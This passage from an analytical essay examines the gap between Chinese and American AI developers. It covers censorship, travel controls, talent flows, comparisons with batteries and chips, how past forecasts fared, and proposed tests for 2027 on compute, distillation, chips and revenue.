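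The rules clearly affect what Chinese models say about politics, but there is little sign that they make the models less capable. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. Perplexity reported that the new version's scores on mathematics and reasoning tests were about the same as the original's. So the censorship that DeepSeek added after pre-training probably didn't reduce R1's reasoning ability much. The experiment can't show whether filtering the pre-training text did any harm, because Perplexity couldn't restore what DeepSeek had left out.

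Chinese models' weaknesses don't look like effects of censorship either. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 on contest mathematics but far behind on hacking and abstract puzzles, none of which are political. *The State of Chinese AI* raises the separate problem that nobody wants to preserve old Chinese web pages that may become politically dangerous. That would leave less Chinese text for training, but developers can also use text in English and other languages.

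Travel restrictions are more recent. Beijing had reportedly stopped some senior AI engineers from going abroad by May 2026, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the controls to prominent startup founders, and that some executives' spouses and children now needed approval even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, notes in its account of the report that the controls are not a complete ban.

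Beijing also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company with Chinese roots. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) attributes the decision to concern about the transfer of advanced technology. The decision made selling to a large American company, a common way for founders to get rich, look much less certain.

Such measures may keep expertise in China, but they also make it harder for researchers to attend conferences and work with foreigners. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site. The controls began only a few months ago, too recently for any effect on Chinese models to appear.

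Beijing has also supported AI companies publicly since 2025. Officials invited Liang to a symposium that January to give his views on government policy, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. The government launched an $8.2 billion AI fund that month. The fund later invested 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek and was the only outside investor to receive voting rights. In July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the national AI conference in Shanghai the day after Moonshot released K3. Semafor reports that he presented Beijing as a benefactor of open-source AI.

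AI founders therefore have less reason to fear Ma's fate than they did in 2021. But official support brings closer supervision, and Beijing restricts their travel because it considers them valuable. That support doesn't protect them from investigation either. InternetUA cites a September report that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude.

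### Confidence and the habit of following

Liang gave his explanation of China's lag in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, which ChinaTalk translated. He said that companies like ByteDance and Tencent made plenty of money, but that Chinese companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people for research.

Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the world's leaders to get the same result. He thought weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and learning less from their data doubled it again. If better methods halved the compute required every six months, this fourfold gap would amount to a year of progress. Liang thought the real gap was "between originality and imitation", rather than the one or two years people often cited.

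Liang did not think this was permanent and blamed habits from an earlier stage of China's economic growth. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. His interview therefore supports both the institutional explanation and the one based on chip restrictions.

DeepSeek's latent attention is an example of what Liang meant by organising research differently. The idea came from a young researcher's personal interest, and DeepSeek gave a team months to make it work. One AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the outset. Liang had needed similar confidence to pursue his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster. Fortune (2025) quotes a business partner who heard the plan and thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could build one.

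DeepSeek fits the institutional explanation quite well. Its hedge fund money freed it from the usual pressures, so it had no state investor to sue Liang and no deadline for a listing. If original work appears where those pressures are absent, they may well prevent it elsewhere. But DeepSeek is evidence against the broader idea that China's education or culture makes its researchers unoriginal. Everyone on its V2 team had trained in China, and most of its staff were recent graduates or students finishing doctorates.

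Moonshot fits this pattern less well, because it took a large risk with K3 despite having outside investors and selling subscriptions. Both companies did better than much larger Chinese rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic similarly overtook Meta and Amazon in the United States. Caution at large companies is therefore not unique to China, though there may be more of it there.

DeepSeek has become less of an exception since the interview, because the cost of chips and staff led it to take outside money. According to Jiang, Liang told investors that the company was interested only in making its models more intelligent. The terms of the deal let him stick to that goal.

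Even DeepSeek's success came partly from developing what others had invented. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo described R1 as development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed, rather than a breakthrough "from 0 to 1". He thought such development could have more impact than the original invention.

### Where Chinese researchers work

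Gwern also asked who would want to study abroad and become suspect at home. Many Chinese researchers who went to the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading researchers who were working there in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still doing research at American universities or companies, according to Ben's Bites' *87 of the top 100 Chinese AI researchers*. American laboratories depend on these researchers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

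Younger researchers are more likely to stay in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Nearly 70% of those with a first degree from China were still there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. About half of all authors had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019.

The two findings are compatible because the 100 researchers had already settled in the United States by 2019. Some may still return. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* finds that researchers who come back tend to do so after seven to ten years abroad. If that pattern holds, many who left in 2019 will decide whether to return between 2026 and 2029.

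People who return to China can be very valuable. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) traced the careers of DeepSeek's contributors. About 70% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China. The 80 contributors who had worked or studied at an American institution were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them were now in China. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also studied in the United States, earning his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019.

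China therefore has plenty of AI researchers, but conference papers are a poor guide to who can run a frontier training project, because the leading companies publish little. Chinese companies seem to think they need more people with experience running such projects. In late 2024 Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan were expanding their offices in California, and a former OpenAI researcher told Olcott that Chinese companies were bombarding them with approaches. If Beijing's travel controls spread, researchers who take jobs with these companies may be less willing to move to China.

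### Electric cars, batteries and chips

China has become a leader in other industries under the same political system. The country made more than 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. Two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, supplied over half of the world's electric car batteries that year.

The state took on much of the risk in electric cars. It subsidised buyers for more than a decade and, for several years, effectively limited the subsidies to cars with Chinese batteries. When the electric carmaker NIO nearly ran out of money in 2020, the city of Hefei led a 7-billion-yuan rescue. The investors who sue failed founders often represent local governments, but the support for electric cars shows that Chinese officials can tolerate risk when they have decided that an industry matters.

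Batteries also suited a follower. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, two decades before CATL existed, and the technology improved gradually, so Chinese companies had time to learn it. They then gained an advantage from large factories and a huge home market. In the earlier algebra, a follower overtakes the leader if its own research outpaces the leader's progress, which is easier when that progress is slow.

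China has done much worse in advanced chipmaking, despite years of state spending before the export controls. ASML and its suppliers needed about two decades to bring their most advanced lithography to market, and much of the necessary knowledge is unpublished and held by only a few companies. The controls also prevent Chinese manufacturers from buying the machines.

AI resembles both industries in some ways. Developers can copy methods quickly, as in batteries, but they need chips that China can't make in sufficient numbers, and the frontier moves much faster than battery technology did. The comparison weakens the claim that Chinese institutions prevent technological leadership in general. Those institutions could still be a handicap where success depends on betting early on an unproven idea, because the state backed electric cars after others had shown that the technology worked. The battery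 maker CATL has also invested 5 billion yuan in DeepSeek.

### Why Europe and Japan trail further

Europe and Japan have independent courts, let their researchers travel freely and can buy American chips, yet their AI developers are further behind the frontier than China's. The European Union's economy is about as large as China's, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Europe lacks several things that China has. Epoch AI's figures put the combined US and Chinese share of the world's AI compute at about 82%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. City AM cites an estimate that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Europe also has no equivalent of Alibaba or ByteDance, which can fund AI with profits from their other businesses. Chinese internet companies grew so large partly because Beijing blocked Google and Facebook, so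 in this respect China's restrictive institutions helped its AI sector.

Open economies also lose companies and money to the United States. Google bought the London startup DeepMind in 2014, and its researchers now help build Gemini. Japan's SoftBank has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. Beijing blocked a similar deal, Meta's purchase of Manus. Such controls may discourage Chinese founders, but they also help China keep talent and capital of the kind that Europe and Japan lose.

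## How past predictions fared and which tests would decide

People can fit almost any explanation of China's lag to past events. Predictions are a harder test, and several are now old enough to score.

### Gwern's three questions

Gwern ended *The State of Chinese AI* in November 2024 with questions for readers to ask themselves 6, 12 and 18 months later. Gwern gave no probabilities but clearly expected each answer to favour the West.

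The six-month question was where "the latest and greatest research result everyone is rushing to imitate" had come from. By early 2025 that result was the reasoning model. OpenAI had introduced it with o1 two months before Gwern wrote, and *Uncomfortably close* (2025) describes the race to copy it, in which Alibaba released its own version before Google did. But OpenAI kept its method secret, so the method developers could copy was the one DeepSeek published with R1 in January. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value the following week, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), although Gwern had written that there was nothing in models like DeepSeek's to "really stir the animal spirits".

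Much of the copying happened inside China. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) reports that nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open source, which engineers credited to DeepSeek's example. Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), said that some Chinese laboratories started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many got close to the best open models in just six months.

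Gwern was partly wrong here. In February 2025 most people would have answered "China". By late May the answer was less clear, because DeepSeek's update to R1 attracted little attention, and Mowshowitz judged it "definitely not at the frontier" in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*. Anyone who traces the idea back to o1 would still answer "America". Gwern also asked whether people would be reading papers in Mandarin or English, but that test is useless because DeepSeek published its R1 report in English.

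The 12-month question was whether the world's best AI data centre was in mainland China, and it was not. Epoch AI's growth rate for the largest American data centre implies about 350,000 H100-equivalents by November 2025, when Huawei's Horinger site had no more than about 41,000. Even a Chinese site several times as large as Horinger would have been smaller than the American one.

The 18-month question was whether readers were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was "substantially, undeniably better" than any Western one. In May 2026 they had little reason to. CAISI had just put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in March, Arena's users had rated models from four American companies above every Chinese model. A commenter on *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* reported a massive difference between Kimi and Claude Opus in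 agent work and said benchmarks didn't fully capture it. There doesn't seem to be a survey of which models people chose for their hardest work, but Gwern was almost certainly right.

Both successes were easy, however. How much a correct prediction supports a view depends on whether rival views predicted the same thing:

strength of evidence = probability of the result if the view is right / probability if its rival is right

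People who blamed chips alone would also have expected the best data centre to be American. If Gwern's account gave that result a 99% chance and theirs gave it 97%, the likelihood ratio is 1.02, which is almost no evidence either way. The 18-month question is also a weak test, because Gwern would have been right even if the best Chinese model had equalled the best American one. The six-month question was the most demanding, and Gwern did worst on it.

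### Rival forecasts

Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, judged in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind and that the lag was shortening. The estimate was reasonable, though a little below Epoch AI's seven-month average. It relied partly on ratings like Arena's, which can make a long lag look short. The lag grew over the rest of the year, to more than eight months by the end of December.

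Recorded Future also thought Chinese models might lead at times or in some fields, and Kimi K3 did lead in front-end coding. Stanford HAI says the two countries' models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but the Arena chart in its *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows American models ahead throughout. Recorded Future's main prediction, that China was unlikely to overtake the United States for good by 2030, looks right so far but can't be settled yet.

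In October 2025, Air Street Press (2025) predicted that "a Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard" within a year. Before grading the prediction, the same publisher wrote in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* that a "narrow subtask win" would not be enough, and that the lead should cover broad ability and survive routine updates. It then graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had come first on Arena's web development board, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reported that K3 reached only the top ten on Arena's general text board. K3's results therefore meet the prediction's original wording but not the stricter standard. A year after the prediction, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier as a race between Anthropic,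 OpenAI and Google.

Claims that the lead had vanished or was growing have tended to depend on which models had just been released. Brand and Lambert saw a widening gap in CAISI's chart in May 2026, and two months later K3 came within about five months of the frontier. Axios and Fedasiuk then declared that China had caught up, and two months after that K3 was ninth on the Artificial Analysis index. Both were fair readings of some evidence at the time, but neither held up for long.

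The analysts mentioned by Fortune had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable until early 2027. They may yet be right about general ability, because scaling01 estimated that K3 scored below Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). China moved faster in hacking. The commenter who compared Kimi with Opus in spring 2026 thought a "kimi 3" could plausibly match Anthropic's Mythos by about the end of the year. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched the newer Mythos 5 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

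More forecasts can soon be checked. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of 161 around 23 December 2026 and Z.ai around 31 December, with ranges extending to February and April 2027 respectively. scaling01's trend lines also showed Moonshot overtaking Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027. scaling01 doubted that the index measured general ability, and later revisions to the index have made this forecast impossible to score as written. Lin Junyang's estimate of a 20% chance that a Chinese company will lead the world within three to five years can't be scored before 2029.

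### Tests for 2027

A better test would fix the models, the measure and the threshold in advance. A single release can change the lag by months, so the best measure is Epoch AI's daily comparison of released models, averaged over at least a year. The thresholds below are judgements, set so that one good or bad model would rarely be enough to cross them.

| Test | The lag is structural | China has caught up | Only chips are missing | China is running a different race |
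|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less overseas compute: average lag over the next year | For: stays at 6–8 months. Against: passes 10 months | For: under 3 months. Against: 6 months or more | For: passes 10 months. Against: stays at 6–8 months | For: fewer flagships, but use of cheap models keeps growing. Against: companies ration customers to protect flagship training |
| Harder distillation: change in lag on private tests | For: grows by 3 months or more. Against: grows by less than 1 | For: grows by less than 1 month. Against: grows by 3 or more | For: grows most at companies with the fewest chips. Against: grows as much at well-supplied ones | For: grows, and companies make little effort to close it. Against: companies move money into original frontier research |
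| Plentiful chips: average lag two years later | For: still 5 months or more. Against: under 3 months | For: Chinese models sometimes lead broad indexes. Against: they never do | For: under 3 months. Against: 5 months or more despite heavy spending on training | For: most new chips serve customers. Against: most go to frontier research and training |
| A new research direction from China | For: none by the end of 2029. Against: one that leading foreign laboratories adopt | For: one by the end of 2029. Against: none | For: one follows a large increase in a company's chips. Against: none, even at well-supplied companies | For: it makes AI cheaper or improves robots. Against: it raises the abilities of the best models |
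| Chinese AI revenue reaches a fifth of American | For: the lag then shrinks by 2 months or more. Against: no change, though companies could buy chips | For: customers pay American prices. Against: they pay less than half | For: no change, because companies can't buy chips. Against: the lag shrinks without more chips | For: the money comes mainly from factories, offices and devices. Against: companies spend most of it on frontier training |

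**Overseas compute.** This test would use Epoch AI's index and the companies' release dates. Some existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence under the November rule, so a full year of evidence won't be available before early 2028. The time between Moonshot's releases will give an earlier sign. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, so the next one after K3.1 Pro would be due in late April 2027. If Moonshot loses all access to overseas compute, the forecast reported by The Business Times implies a release in late October or later.

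The main confounder is timing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and American AI companies clamping down at the same time. Chinese releases had also slowed before the rule. On 22 November, 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) wrote that Chinese model releases had been quiet for over three months, overlooking K3.1 Pro, and blamed tight funding as well as a lack of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restricts chip design and manufacturing, so not all of its effects will come from lost rentals. A longer lag would show that chips matter, but other factors could also have contributed.

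**Distillation.** Comparing different abilities could partly separate the two crackdowns. A shortage of compute should slow progress in everything, whereas losing access to American models' answers should do most harm in subjects those models teach freely, such as coding. Their safeguards already block many hacking requests, so hacking can serve as a rough control:

lag due to lost distillation ≈ change in coding lag − change in hacking lag

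If the coding lag rose from four months to eight and the hacking lag from four to six, about two months of the increase in the coding lag would be due to lost distillation. Hacking is an imperfect control because Anthropic found that distillation could improve hacking even when the answers contained little about it.

CAISI's PortBench and Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase can provide private coding and office-work scores, and the UK AI Security Institute can provide the hacking results. The test needs models trained almost entirely after the safeguards tightened, so it probably has to wait until late 2027. The delayed GLM-5.5 may be too early. The main confounder is that developers can switch teacher models, as Constantin reports Moonshot has done. A company that loses chips also has more reason to distill, so the two restrictions may do more damage together than separately.

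**Plentiful chips.** Giving Chinese labs plenty of chips would be the best way to test whether they are behind for structural reasons or only because they lack chips, but American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The test would need only one rich company, such as ByteDance or Alibaba, to have at least half as much compute as a leading American lab for a year. Company accounts and Epoch AI's chip estimates could show roughly when that happened.

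The effect would take time to appear. In the earlier six-month example, raising the follower's own research from 60% to 80% of the leader's speed would eventually cut the lag to three months, but the lag would still be 4.3 months after one year and 3.6 after two. The main confounder is how the company uses the chips, because using them to serve customers does little to test whether it could reach the frontier.

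Gwern's six-month question needs a stricter definition of a new research direction. It could count a direction only if at least two leading foreign laboratories change their research plans because of it within a year. Without such a rule, graders can be very generous. For example, the State of AI Report scored a 2018 prediction of a "significant research breakthrough" in China as a hit because Chinese teams had won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes.

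Technical reports and interviews with researchers would supply the evidence, but secrecy is a serious confounder because American companies rarely publish what they use or when they discovered it. Even published ideas can be hard to attribute. In November 2026, Willison came across looped Transformers twice within a week, in Z.ai's GLM-5.4 and in a model from the American company Thinking Machines, but the idea was already eight years old.

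A success would be informative immediately, but it would take years without one to learn much. If one such direction appeared each year and China had a one-in-four chance of starting it, there would still be a 42% chance (0.75³) that China started none in three years.

**Revenue.** Chinese developers need to grow very quickly to keep their share. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual run rate more than tripled between the start of 2026 and late summer, according to *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic's alone rose by $18 billion between May and July. That increase exceeds the combined run rate of the seven leading Chinese developers.

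A lower threshold is whether a startup can pay for a frontier training run from what it earns. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations costs about $750 million. With a gross margin of 26%, Z.ai would need annual revenue of $2.9 billion to cover the run alone, before salaries or experiments, compared with its mid-2026 run rate of $1.8 billion.

Z.ai's and MiniMax's accounts for the first half of 2027, due around August, will be more reliable than run rates. Figures for Moonshot are especially rough. NDTV cites a Bloomberg report of about $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June 2026, while Rhodium Group's mid-2026 estimate is $1 billion. A stock market listing, which Bloomberg said Moonshot was preparing, would produce audited figures. Higher revenue would probably take at least another year to affect the lag. The main confounder is that better models also bring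 in more revenue, so a rise in revenue would be evidence that weak demand had been holding Chinese developers back only if it came before the lag shrank.
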